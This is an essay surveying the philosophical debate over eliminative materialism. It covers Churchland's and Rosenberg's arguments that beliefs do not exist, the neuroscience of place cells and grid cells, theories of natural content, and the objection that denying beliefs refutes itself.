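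Churchland's third premise concerns the history of folk psychology, which people once used to explain even the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. Over the last two or three thousand years they have stopped doing so, and he says they are still hardly better at explaining human behaviour than Sophocles was. Horgan and Woodward doubt that people have improved so little. They suggest that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained behaviour more by fixed character, as Jane Austen's novels do, and that people now give more weight to circumstances and unconscious motives. Psychologists have also used states much like beliefs and desires in theories that made surprising predictions, and experiments have confirmed some of those predictions.

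More importantly, Horgan and Woodward argue that a lack of change is poor evidence of error. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock shattered a pot, or that a camel died for lack of water. These judgements haven't developed much, and they are true. Someone who explains a neighbour's behaviour is using causal principles, not trying to discover new ones, so there is no reason to expect progress. The failure to explain the wind by its desires doesn't count against explaining people by theirs, since the wind has no brain.

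The Churchlands also argue from the history of common sense. Folk physics and folk biology were badly wrong, so folk psychology, whose subject is harder, is probably wrong too. This is a reason to expect mistakes, perhaps serious ones. But the errors of folk physics were mostly about how things move, and physicists corrected them without denying that those things exist.

Churchland puts most weight on the fourth premise. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, and he sees no sign that beliefs and desires will fit into it. Horgan and Woodward agree that no law is likely to match each kind of belief with a kind of brain state, but deny that this makes folk psychology false. They draw on Donald Davidson's view that each particular belief is a particular brain state even without such a law, and complain that Churchland never mentions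 this possibility. It shows that beliefs could exist without fitting neatly into neuroscience, but not that they do exist. A defender of almost any discredited theory could also claim that its states were identical to physical ones, without any pattern that science could describe.

### The alchemists' defence

Functionalists have a more general reply to the fourth premise, since they never expected the categories of folk psychology to match those of neuroscience. Churchland answers that alchemy could be defended in the same way.

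According to Churchland, the alchemists thought that matter owed its properties to spirits, mainly mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit of mercury made metals shiny and able to melt, while sulphur gave them some of their other features and also explained those of their ores. A metal contained these two spirits in the right combination. The alchemists had some success working with materials, but he thinks this came mostly from skills passed from master to apprentice and not from the theory.

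In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries the chemistry of Lavoisier and Dalton replaced what remained of this tradition. Churchland imagines that alchemy had survived a little longer as part of common sense and had found a clever defender. The defender says that nobody need believe in immaterial spirits. To be "ensouled by mercury" is to be in a functional state that makes a thing reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other things in the same state, and many different substances can be in that state. Gold is anything that has the whole set of typical features, regardless of its atoms. The defender concludes that alchemy describes a level of organisation that atomic chemistry leaves out, so chemists cannot refute it. The defender can even claim that alchemists know several ways to make gold, since in this weakened sense of "gold" they do.

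Churchland thinks that this functionalist defence of alchemy would have seemed sensible at the time, though the theory was terrible. One could defend phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine in the same way. He concludes that functionalists can't save folk psychology just by calling it abstract, because they could have said the same of any set of inner states described in folklore. He thinks an eliminativist can still accept that the correct theory of the mind will be functional, as long as it resembles folk psychology no more than chemistry resembles alchemy.

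The story leaves open how to tell a good functional theory from a bad one. Natural selection is a good one. It applies to anything that reproduces and passes on its differences, whatever it is made of, and nobody thinks its abstractness is a trick. It also explains things that are not part of its definition, such as why bacteria become resistant to drugs. Functional alchemy explains almost nothing. If being ensouled by mercury just is being shiny and able to melt, then that property can't explain why a metal shines. The alchemical categories also fail to predict the results of further tests. Two metals may have the same colour and lustre but differ in density and in how they react with acid, and chemists can predict these differences only by sorting the metals in another way.

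Belief does fairly well on the first test. If the woman's belief about the shop were only a tendency to walk there, it would not explain her walk. But she could have acquired it from a sign or a neighbour, and it could also lead her to give a visitor directions or, if she had quarrelled with the baker, to shop elsewhere. Someone who infers the belief from one of these facts can predict the others. Whether belief will pass the second test depends on what scientists discover. *In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit, 1990) argues that the evidence that people satisfy folk psychology is unusually strong because the theory is purely functional, but a defender of alchemy could have said something similar about gold until chemists found a better way to sort metals.

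### The argument from predictive success

Functionalists therefore need evidence that folk psychology is true, and the obvious evidence is people's success in using it to predict one another. Fodor and Patricia Kitcher both argued in the 1980s that the best explanation of this success is that folk psychology is roughly true and that beliefs exist. The success is easy to check. In Stich and Ravenscroft's example, almost everyone predicts that a driver approaching a red light will stop, and the driver usually does.

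Churchland accepts that folk psychology is successful, but replies that people remember its successes, overlook its failures and interpret doubtful cases in its favour, as believers in false theories have often done. Another objection is that many of the predictions don't depend on beliefs. Anyone who has watched traffic can predict that the driver will stop without thinking about her mind. Komorowska-Mach attributes the success to the practice of understanding people, and argues that "belief" enters only when people, and then philosophers, put that practice into words. Simulation theory suggests something similar. If the neighbour predicts the woman's choice by making it himself, his success shows that their minds work alike, not that any theory of minds is true.

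Some predictions are harder to explain away. Suppose a friend phones the woman and says the shop has moved to Mill Road. Anyone who overhears the call and knows she wants bread can predict that she will walk to Mill Road. Her habits would suggest the old address, and no social rule requires people to go to Mill Road. The prediction depends on what the caller said and on whether the woman accepted it. It also holds if the caller was wrong and there is no shop there. A simulator has to take account of the same things, because he must pretend that the shop is on Mill Road before he can work out where she will go.

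This is good evidence that the call changed some state inside her, which now combines with what she wants to guide her to a particular place. It doesn't show that this state has every feature that folk psychology attributes to a belief. Astronomers who believed in crystal spheres predicted the positions of the planets quite well, because the regularities they had found were real even though the spheres were not. An eliminativist can say the same about beliefs, but then needs a theory that predicts the walk to Mill Road at least as well without including anything like a belief.

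Churchland had no theory to replace folk psychology in 1981, and said his sketches of one lacked substance. In the first sketch, scientists discover that a person's inner states are like solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence the person would confidently assert is only a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, like a shadow on a wall. Churchland counts this as the elimination of beliefs, because the real laws of thought would apply to the shapes, not to anything like the sentences. But he also says the sentences would carry significant information about the shapes. So a realist could reply that the scientists have found out what beliefs are, and that they are more complicated than anyone had thought.

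## The argument that brains contain no content

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks that neuroscientists have now supplied the replacement for folk psychology that Paul Churchland lacked. In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) argues that experiments on memory and navigation show how brains store information and use it to guide behaviour, and that nothing in the process has content. This is a more direct attack than Churchland's, because beliefs might exist even if folk psychology explains little about sleep or learning, but a state that isn't about anything can't be a belief.

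### Rosenberg's argument

Rosenberg starts from the way beliefs and desires are supposed to work together. The woman who walks to the shop has a great many beliefs, perhaps including the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and a great many desires. Her belief that the shop sells bread joins up with her desire for bread, and not with her desire for a holiday, because of what each is about. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

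1. Beliefs and desires cause actions by pairing up according to their contents.
2. So if people have beliefs and desires, some states of their brains have contents, and these contents affect what the brain does.
3. Neuroscientists have found out how a rat's brain acquires, stores and uses information about where the rat is.
4. Everything in this process depends on which neurons fire, when and how strongly they fire, and which other neurons they affect. Experimenters can work out from the firing where the rat is, but the rat does not.
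5. So the states that guide the rat have no content.
6. Human brains work in the same way.
7. So people have no beliefs or desires.

Rosenberg accepts that neurons carry information, but only in a statistical sense. One event carries information about another in this sense if it changes how probable the other is. Smoke carries information about fire in this way, although smoke is neither true nor false. In a *Time* column, *How History Gets Things Wrong*, he adds that neurons throughout the brain all send the same kind of electrical signal. He states the fourth step in the essay *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?*: experimenters decode rats' firing patterns, but the rats don't.

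If there is no content in the brain, Rosenberg has to explain why people are so sure there is. He thinks our ancestors on the African savannah needed to cooperate, and that treating one another as having beliefs and desires helped them predict what a few people nearby would do over short periods. Language then, in his view, filled consciousness with silent speech, which people mistake for thoughts with meanings. On this account, folk psychology is like Ptolemy's astronomy, which was useful for more than a thousand years even though it was false.

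To weaken trust in introspection, Rosenberg uses an example from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who asked readers to listen to the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". Most people hear only noise until they learn that "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow. Then they hear a sentence saying that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the listener can feel the content arrive. Rosenberg thinks only the accompanying mental images have changed. He may be right that the feeling proves nothing, but the listener can also now say whether the dogs that are followed do any following themselves. Abilities like this could be good evidence of content even if the feeling is an unreliable sign of it.

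In *The End of Histories?*, Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth (2020) see a tension in calling folk psychology both useful and completely wrong. The two claims are consistent, since a false theory can track a real pattern, as astronomy with crystal spheres did. But we still need to know what pattern folk psychology tracks. Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth quote Rosenberg's answer, that it treats people and animals as "ends-means systems". If treating people this way predicts what they do, they may well have something like ends and something like a view of the means.

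### Place cells, grid cells and ripples

The research Rosenberg relies on began with Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. In 1953 a surgeon tried to relieve Molaison's epilepsy by removing tissue on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events.

Eric Kandel studied what changes in the nervous system when an animal learns. In his best-known experiments, a sea slug that had received a shock pulled in its gill more strongly when touched. Kandel found that the shock made sensory neurons release more of their chemical signal onto the neurons that move the gill. Repeated shocks made the neurons produce new proteins and grow new connections, and the response then stayed strong for days or weeks. He later studied similar mechanisms in the hippocampus of mice. Rosenberg concludes that learning changes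 the connections between neurons rather than adding statements to a store.

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. Some fired mainly when the rat was in a particular part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists call these neurons place cells, and the area where each one fires its place field. Different cells have different fields, which together cover the space. When an animal enters a new environment, its place cells usually change their fields. Cells that are next to each other in the hippocampus need not have neighbouring fields, so Rosenberg is right that nobody will find a picture of the room laid out across the tissue.

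May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize with O'Keefe, discovered grid cells in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires in many places, and if one marked the floor wherever the rat was when the cell fired, the marks would form a regular pattern of triangles. Grid cells differ in how far apart their marks are and in where the pattern begins, so a group of them can locate the rat much more exactly than one can, as the two hands of a clock together show the time better than the minute hand alone. Other neurons in the same region respond to the direction of the rat's head, its speed or the edges of the space.

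Place cells also fire when an animal is resting or asleep, especially during sharp wave ripples. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes these as bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus, lasting between 40 and 120 milliseconds. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from 50 to 100 place cells at a time while rats explored a platform and while they slept before and afterwards. Pairs of cells that had fired together during exploration tended to fire together in the sleep that followed. Later experiments found that whole sequences of place cells fired again in the order the rat had passed through their fields, but much faster. Rosenberg says a hundred times faster, though Albert Lee and Wilson measured about twenty times in 2002. Rosenberg thinks that ripples move information about places into long-term storage in the cortex.

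These discoveries let experimenters tell where a rat is from the firing of its neurons alone. So far, though, the evidence consists mostly of correlations between firing and location.

### Whether the rat decodes

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Rosenberg says that neuroscientists can construct a map of the rat's surroundings from its neurons, but that the rat's brain neither constructs a map nor consults one. This is surely true if consulting a map means looking at it and interpreting it. But a brain state's content can't depend on something in the brain interpreting it, because the interpreter would need states with content too, and so on without end.

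Rosenberg makes the same point himself, using the example of Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He says that Watson's circuits mean something only because people interpret them, and that our brain states mean nothing because nobody interprets our brains. But a brain state could instead get its content from how the rest of the brain uses it.

A correlation between brain activity and something in the world doesn't show that the brain uses the activity to represent that thing. A doctor can estimate a man's age from a brain scan, but the man's brain doesn't use those signs of ageing to keep track of how old he is. Likewise, scientists can work out where a rat is from the firing of its place cells, but the rat's brain might not use the firing to keep track of its location. To find out, experimenters have to change the firing and see what the animal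 does.

De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation*, did this with sleeping mice. They put electrodes in the hippocampus and the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that mice will work to stimulate. While a mouse explored an open arena, the researchers chose one place cell and found its place field. The mouse then slept, and for an hour a computer gave it a rewarding pulse whenever the chosen cell fired. More than a third of the pulses came during sharp wave ripples, although ripples took up only about 1.4 per cent of the sleep. When the mice woke and returned to the arena, they spent four to five times as long in the cell's place field as before, and they reached it sooner from various starting points. The same procedure had no such effect in mice that did not find the pulses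 rewarding.

The main sleep experiment used only five mice. The researchers did not assign animals to conditions at random, and they knew which condition each animal was in. They report a probability of 0.043 that chance alone would produce such a result, but this is the lowest value their test can give with five animals, and means only that all five changed in the same direction. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) argue in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* that a rewarding pulse probably also affects neurons elsewhere in the brain that are active at the same time, so the change in behaviour may not be due to the place cell alone.

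Robinson and colleagues avoided this problem by activating place cells directly. They held a mouse's head still while it ran on a wheel, which moved it along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To get sugar water, the mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone near the far end and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended in failure. After about 17 training sessions, the mice succeeded on roughly 61 per cent of trials.

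The researchers had given the neurons one protein that glows when a cell is active and another that lets light activate it. They could record from about 600 neurons at once, identify the place cells, and use a laser to activate the ones they chose. They did this for one second whenever a mouse reached the middle of the track, well before the reward zone. In 12 sessions with 8 mice, they activated cells whose place fields were in the reward zone, and on average only about 15 of these cells responded. The mice licked more in the middle of the track, as they normally would in the reward zone. They did not lick more when the researchers activated place cells for the start of the track, or neurons that were not place cells, although the group of non-place cells contained more neurons. When the researchers activated start-zone cells, the mice more often ran past the reward zone, as if they thought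 they were further back than they were.

A few of the reward-zone cells may have responded to the reward itself and not to the place, though Robinson and colleagues estimate that there were only one or two of these in an average session. The laser probably also activated some neurons they had not targeted. But stimulating the two groups of place cells had different effects, each roughly suited to the place where those cells normally fire, which is hard to explain by stray light or general excitement.

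Rosenberg can accept all of this. He says that rats are driven by their neurons' firing, and so were these mice. Training had linked certain neurons to licking, and the laser set off the response. But training linked these particular neurons to licking because they fired where licking brought sugar water. So the relation between the neurons and the place helps explain what the neurons now do. That relation had already shaped the mouse's behaviour when experimenters used it to read the mouse's position.

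The sleep experiment is harder to explain as a trained response, because no mouse had received a reward in the place field before the test. Perhaps the pulses made the cell's firing attractive, so that a mouse that wandered into the field tended to stay. This would explain why the mice spent longer in the field, but would less easily explain why they arrived sooner. A mouse heading for a place from somewhere else seems to need something that relates the two places. De Lavilléon and colleagues conclude that they created an explicit memory, which is a strong conclusion to draw from five mice. Still, their result is some evidence that place cells do more than trigger fixed responses.

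An animal's sense of direction depends on more than place cells. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* describes animals finding new routes to a familiar goal when the hippocampus was not working. According to *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior*, neuroscientists also know surprisingly little about which of the hippocampus's outputs turn its information into action. This limits what anyone can conclude about content, because the case for content depends on how the rest of the brain uses the firing of place cells.

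### Theories of natural content

Philosophers have tried since the 1980s to explain content by ordinary natural relations, without assuming that anyone interprets the state. Fred Dretske began with information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal r carries the information that something, s, has a property F if the signal makes this certain when it was not certain before. If k is what the receiver already knows, then:

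P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in roughly this way. But if content were just this kind of information, no state could be false. In Robinson's experiment, the reward-zone cells fired when the mouse was in the reward zone or when a laser activated them. Their firing therefore carried only the information that one or the other was the case, which was always true. Yet it seems natural to say that the laser made the cells misrepresent where the mouse was. Dretske later revised the theory so that a state comes to represent a condition if learning gives it control over some movement because it indicated that condition. The reward-zone cells came to influence licking because they indicated the reward zone during training, so on this account they misrepresent the mouse's location when they fire elsewhere.

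Ruth Millikan explains what a signal means by appealing to natural selection, and to the systems that use the signal rather than those that produce it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. A signal can be false and still have the function of matching a particular condition, just as a heart that fails still has the function of pumping blood.

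Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, extends this approach to the states that neuroscientists study. Shea starts with something an animal does reliably, which has become stable through natural selection, learning or its contribution to the animal's survival. Inner states have content if the animal does this by processing them, and if they stand in a useful relation to its surroundings that helps to explain why it succeeds. The relation may be a correlation, as with the reward-zone cells. It may also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among the inner states match relations among the things they represent, as distances between dots on a map match distances between towns.

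Place cells might also have structural content. Cells with neighbouring fields tend to fire together or one after another, and the brain could use these relations to plan a route. Rosenberg denies that the neurons map the space, because the tissue does not physically resemble it. But neurons could map a space through the timing of their firing rather than their layout, provided the brain uses that correspondence. Shea accepts Elisabeth Camp's point that we need to know more about how the brain uses place cells before we can say that they form a map.

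Rosenberg thinks that Shea has correctly described what neuroscientists mean by "representation", but that representation in this sense isn't about anything. He points out that Shea sets aside four features of people's beliefs, so that Shea's representations need not be conscious, justify anything to the person who has them, figure in giving reasons to others, or have the structure of sentences. Rosenberg takes this as a tacit admission that neuroscience doesn't support folk psychology. Because Shea sets these features aside, his theory is not by itself a theory of belief. But his representations could still have content unless content requires at least one of these features, and Rosenberg doesn't show that it does.

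### The frog

Even if brain states have content, it may be unclear what that content is. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond best to small, dark, moving objects. A frog will snap at such an object, even a pellet flicked past it, but will starve among dead flies because they don't move. Philosophers have suggested several contents for the state that makes the frog snap.

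| What the state might mean | Reason to think so | Is it false if the object is a pellet? | Is it false if the object is a poisonous fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | The frog's ancestors mostly caught flies | Yes | No |
| There is food | Snapping helped them survive because it fed them | Yes | Yes |
| There is a small, dark, moving thing | This is what the frog's eye responds to | No | No |

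Millikan prefers "food" as the description of what the frog's brain signal represents, and Karen Neander preferred something like "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which description is right. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small, dark, moving things were nearly always flies, and flies were food, so frogs that caught one caught the others. The philosophers agree about how the frog's eye works and how it evolved, and an experiment that revealed more about either might not settle what the signal represents.

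Sometimes the animal's needs do settle what a neuron represents. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, note that neurons in the human retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their closed eyes. Scientists still say that these neurons represent light, because they contribute to seeing by responding to light. It is harder to choose a single content for place cells. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells in rats navigating to a goal in a maze. The cells' firing depended on direction as well as place, and the preferred directions pointed towards spots clustered around the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal, these spots moved towards it. A cell's firing could therefore mean "the rat is here", "the goal is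 that way" or some mixture of the two. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* reports that place cells lost nearly all their sensitivity to place when experimenters restrained the rats, so their firing is not a simple record of where the animal is.

But this doesn't show that these states have no content. The frog's state might mean "fly" or "food", but nobody thinks it means "heron". Its content is inexact, and some realists accept that the contents of beliefs are inexact too. People also have more ways to use their states than frogs do. The woman can read the sign over the shop, ask whether it has any bread left, and turn back if it has become a bank. Each of these actions may fit several contents, but fewer contents fit all of them, just as several vague descriptions of a thief may together fit only one man.

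Frances Egan, who has argued that folk psychology includes few claims about how beliefs work, draws a different conclusion from the trouble over content in neuroscience. As Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Egan thinks that a theory of what neurons compute makes no use of content. Scientists add content as a gloss, which connects the theory to the ability they wanted to explain. This is quite close to Rosenberg's claim that only the experimenters decode. Mace and Roskies object that experimenters need content to find the relevant neurons. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, for example, could not have discovered place cells without comparing the firing with the rat's position. In her reply, Egan agrees that experimenters have to look for a variable such as the rat's position, but one can accept that without thinking that correlation with the variable is content.

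Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content helps to explain behaviour, because neural activity gives later stages of processing information about the surroundings. The laser experiment supports part of each view. Scientists may be free to describe the cells as representing "the reward zone" or "the place to lick", but they can't describe them as representing the start of the track, because that would wrongly predict what the mice do.

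### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think all these theories fail for a deeper reason. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that information, in the only sense natural scientists can take for granted, is covariation, in which one thing regularly varies with another. A tree with a hundred rings is about a hundred years old, but its rings aren't a true or false statement of its age. A state has content only if there are conditions under which it would be true or accurate. Hutto and Myin call the problem of getting from covariation to such conditions the hard problem of content. They think anyone who wants to explain content scientifically must either solve it or accept that simple minds have no content.

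Hutto and Myin think that appealing to natural selection does not solve the problem. Selection can explain why frogs snap at flies and why the snapping is directed at flies rather than leaves, but it doesn't follow that the frog represents the fly as a fly, or as anything else. They therefore accept that a frog can respond to particular things in its surroundings without representing them. But they are not eliminativists about people's beliefs, because they think that content arises when people master language and take part in practices in which others can correct what they say.

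Shea's theory offers the most promising answer to this problem because it uses content to explain behaviour. If a mouse's cells represent where it is, their accuracy can help explain why it succeeds or fails. In Robinson's experiment, mice with active reward-zone cells failed more trials by licking in the wrong place than mice with active start-zone cells did. Hutto and Myin could reply that the cells merely fired outside the conditions in which their response had been useful. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour, so part of the dispute is about how much a state must do before we call it accurate or inaccurate. More recordings from mice are unlikely to settle that.

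If Hutto and Myin are right, Rosenberg's fifth step may be true, but the sixth needs a better argument. Rosenberg bases it on the close similarity between rat and human brains, and researchers have recorded place cells in people too. But people also have language, and a review of Rosenberg's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that content could come from there. On this account, early humans first coordinated their behaviour without content, then developed social norms, and much later developed norms of truth and reference. Talk of beliefs and desires grew out of the resulting practice of giving reasons. We therefore shouldn't expect to find a belief's content by looking only at neurons, just as we couldn't find a banknote's value by looking only at the paper.

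Rosenberg replies that public language has no content either. He relies on Brian Skyrms's work on signalling games, which David Lewis invented. In a simple version, one player sees which of two situations they are in and sends one of two signals. The other player sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both gain if the action suits the situation. At first the signals mean nothing. Skyrms showed that natural selection or simple learning can lead players, even microbes, to use them consistently. For Rosenberg, this shows that coordination doesn't require meaning. But one could equally take the game as a simple model of how signals acquire meaning, since the second player comes to rely on the signal to choose the action that suits the situation. Denying content to all language also seems to deprive Rosenberg's own claims of meaning, an objection eliminativists have long had to answer.

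### Content without sentences

Rosenberg assumes that a belief contains a sentence in the brain, and that this sentence makes it the particular belief it is. If so, the place-cell experiments do seem to count against beliefs, because nothing in them resembles a sentence. But many people who think beliefs are real reject this assumption, and some eliminativists think there can be representation without sentences. Patricia Churchland, who like her husband Paul expects neuroscience to transform our idea of the mind, says in *How do neurons know?* (2004) that nervous systems "map the me-relevant parts of the world". She thinks humans, dogs and frogs will represent the same pond differently because they want different things from it. Such a map can misrepresent the pond even though it contains no sentences.

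The experiments also do not rule out sentences in the brain. Rosenberg stresses that neurons all send the same kind of signal. But a computer stores a novel as a pattern of electrical charges of only two kinds, and someone who measured the charges one at a time would find nothing that looked like a sentence. If there are sentences in the brain, they too would be patterns across many neurons. To test for them, neuroscientists would have to study how such patterns combine, for example whether "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" share parts in the brain as they do on the page. The experiments on rats' sense of place were not designed to do this, and the way a rat's brain represents location is a poor guide to how a person stores the fact that 2 is the only even prime.

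The experiments bear on Rosenberg's first two steps, which concern how beliefs and desires pair up. When the goal in Ormond and O'Keefe's maze has moved, a rat in the same part of the maze should take a different path, and the rats' place cells changed in a way that could guide it there. This is at least a little like a belief about where one is combining with a desire to be somewhere else. It fits less well with folk psychology's treatment of the belief and the desire as two states, because the same cells seem to carry information about both the rat's location and the direction of the goal.

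## Whether denying that there are beliefs refutes itself

If Rosenberg is right that neither brains nor words have content, it is hard to see how his own books can be about anything. Critics have raised objections of this kind since Broad did in 1925, and in 1987 Lynne Rudder Baker called the denial of beliefs "cognitive suicide". The objection has a simple version, about assertion, and a more complicated one, about truth.

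### Asserting and believing

The simple version goes roughly like this:

1. An eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
2. Anyone who sincerely says something believes it.
3. So the eliminativist believes that there are no beliefs.
4. So there is at least one belief, and eliminativism is false.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" does not contradict itself, since it would be true of a world that contained only rocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem is supposed to arise when an eliminativist asserts it. Similarly, nobody can truthfully say aloud "I am not speaking", although the sentence is true of most people most of the time.

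The argument therefore depends on the link between sincere speech and belief, which eliminativists reject as part of folk psychology. They accept that people make claims and defend them, but deny that beliefs are involved. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, complains that the argument begins by describing the eliminativist in the terms she wants to abandon. He thinks that beliefs exist, but that the argument is a bad way to show it.

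Paul Churchland made the same complaint in 1981, using a parallel he credited to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones because they contained a substance called vital spirit. Suppose a critic denies that vital spirit exists. A vitalist replies that if the critic is right, he has no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words are meaningless. The critic is plainly alive, but that doesn't show that he has vital spirit, because something else may keep him alive.

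The parallel holds in one important respect, because the vitalist and the critic of eliminativism both use a premise from the disputed theory to prove that theory. The anti-vitalist could also be right even though nobody in the seventeenth century could explain life in any other way.

The parallel with vitalism is weaker in another respect. Both sides could see that the anti-vitalist was alive by watching him breathe and move. Sincere assertion is harder to recognise without bringing in belief, because saying something sincerely seems to mean saying what one believes. If so, sincere assertion requires belief by definition. But the eliminativist can then deny that she spoke sincerely in this sense. On her view she wasn't lying either, since liars say what they believe to be false. She still needs some other way to distinguish making a claim from lying, acting or talking in one's sleep.

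Critics may find it perverse for an eliminativist to deny that she has beliefs, because her beliefs are obvious from what she does. In *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, a review of Rosenberg's 2018 book, van Woudenberg (2020) compares Rosenberg to a fully dressed woman who says she is naked. He imagines Rosenberg replying that he has to use ordinary language, because there is no other, but thinks differently in private. Van Woudenberg answers that thinking has content too, and that writing the book shows that Rosenberg has beliefs and desires. Writing a book is good evidence of beliefs if folk psychology is roughly right. But eliminativists think something else explains the writing, and the dispute is about which explanation is better.

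### Claims without beliefs

Parent (2022), in *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*, suggests how an eliminativist might describe her own claims. Parent is agnostic about eliminativism, but thinks that its opponents need better arguments. Where S is a person and "p" is any declarative sentence of a language S has learned, Parent proposes this substitute for believing:

S upholds p if and only if S is disposed to utter "p" under Normal conditions.

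To affirm "p" is to utter it under "Normal" conditions, Ruth Millikan's term for the conditions that explain why a practice or trait has lasted. These need not be the most common conditions. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but animals go on producing them because some do. Similarly, people go on saying "The shop sells bread" because hearers can use the sentence to find bread. Liars and actors say it too, but that is not why it has lasted. An eliminativist can therefore affirm that there are no beliefs without believing it.

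This is a rough substitute, and it isn't clear what it implies about a woman who thinks her brother is a thief but is determined never to say so. Helping hearers find things also isn't why the sentence "There are no beliefs" has lasted, so Parent would probably have to explain its Normal use through the use of its separate words. Still, the definition shows that one can at least begin to distinguish claiming from pretending without mentioning belief.

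Parent also offers an answer to Broad's point that a misjudgement about one's own mind is itself a mental state. On this account, people learn a rule for talking about themselves. When a woman is in a state that disposes her to say "The shop sells bread", something in her brain detects that state, as a metal detector detects metal, and disposes her to say "I judge that the shop sells bread". Her mistake is to report a judgement when there is only a disposition to speak. Other speakers will accept her report, but their agreement doesn't make it true. Parent imagines ancient Greeks who all agree that "Zeus is near" is true whenever they hear thunder, even though Zeus is not near.

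But a judgement may not differ from the state Parent describes as much as a god differs from thunder. Some philosophers think that having a belief is just being disposed to speak, act and reason in certain ways. If they are right, the woman has detected part of a belief and made no mistake. Parent thinks there is a difference, because a state with content can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas a disposition is only triggered or not. This gives the eliminativist a consistent account of the mistake, but it doesn't show that people are making it.

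Descartes made a related argument that nobody can doubt that they doubt, because doing so would itself be a doubt. Parent accepts that nobody can rationally doubt that they doubt. But this would also be true if nobody ever doubted anything, so it doesn't follow that people are certain of their own doubts.

### Truth and content

In *The status of content* (1990), Paul Boghossian gave an argument that doesn't depend on what asserting involves. Its target is the eliminativist who rejects beliefs because nothing has content. It goes roughly as follows:

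1. Arguments against content in the mind work equally well against content in language, because they are about content and not about minds.
2. A sentence with content has at least a truth condition, which is how things must be for the sentence to be true.
3. So if the arguments work, no sentence has a truth condition.
4. The eliminativist must then say that sentences ascribing truth conditions to other sentences are either false or not statements of fact at all.
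5. If they are false, they have truth conditions, because a sentence without one can't be false. This contradicts the claim that no sentence has a truth condition.
6. If they don't state facts, they are meaningful sentences without truth conditions. Boghossian thinks that this makes sense only if truth is a real property, and the eliminativist has denied that it is.

The opening premise does not fit every eliminativist. Paul Churchland's main complaint was that folk psychology is a poor theory, and someone can agree with that while accepting that maps and sentences have content. Even Rosenberg's evidence is about neurons, and he extends his conclusion to language partly because of John Searle's view that words get their content from the minds of the people who use them. If words get their content from social practices instead, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests, one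 could accept what Rosenberg says about neurons and avoid Boghossian's argument. But Rosenberg agrees that language has no content, so he has to answer the rest of the argument.

Devitt's answer relies on a distinction between two ideas of truth. On the deflationary idea, to call a sentence true is just to assert it. This is useful when one can't repeat the sentence. Someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture is, for example, can still agree with it by saying that it is true. On the robust idea, truth is a real property of sentences that helps to explain what they mean and how people use them. Eliminativists deny that anything is true in the robust sense, but they can go on using the deflationary one. Instead of saying simply that all ascriptions of truth conditions are false, they can say:

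"S has a robust truth condition" is always false in the deflationary sense.

This only restates the claim that nothing has a robust truth condition, and it doesn't lead to a contradiction. Boghossian thought that using both ideas was a pun on the word "truth", and Devitt replied that one could use a different word for each. Devitt and Rey (1991) say in *Transcending Transcendentalism* that Boghossian later accepted the criticism of this part of his argument.

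Boghossian still thought the eliminativist was in trouble, because she has to use the robust idea to deny that it applies to anything. Devitt and Rey see no difficulty in this, since an atheist can use the word "divine" to say that nothing is divine without admitting that there is a property of divinity. The eliminativist also doesn't have to call any sentence robustly false. She can say that sentences, like stones, are neither robustly true nor robustly false. Barrio (1996), in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semático y verdad*, also concludes that there is no contradiction.

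This seems to be a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but it makes the eliminativist depend heavily on a deflationary theory of truth. If calling a sentence true is just asserting it, she needs an account of assertion that doesn't mention content, which she lacked before. Translation raises a further problem. An English speaker who calls Galileo's Italian sentence about the earth true is asserting an English translation of it, and a translation ordinarily has the same content as the original.

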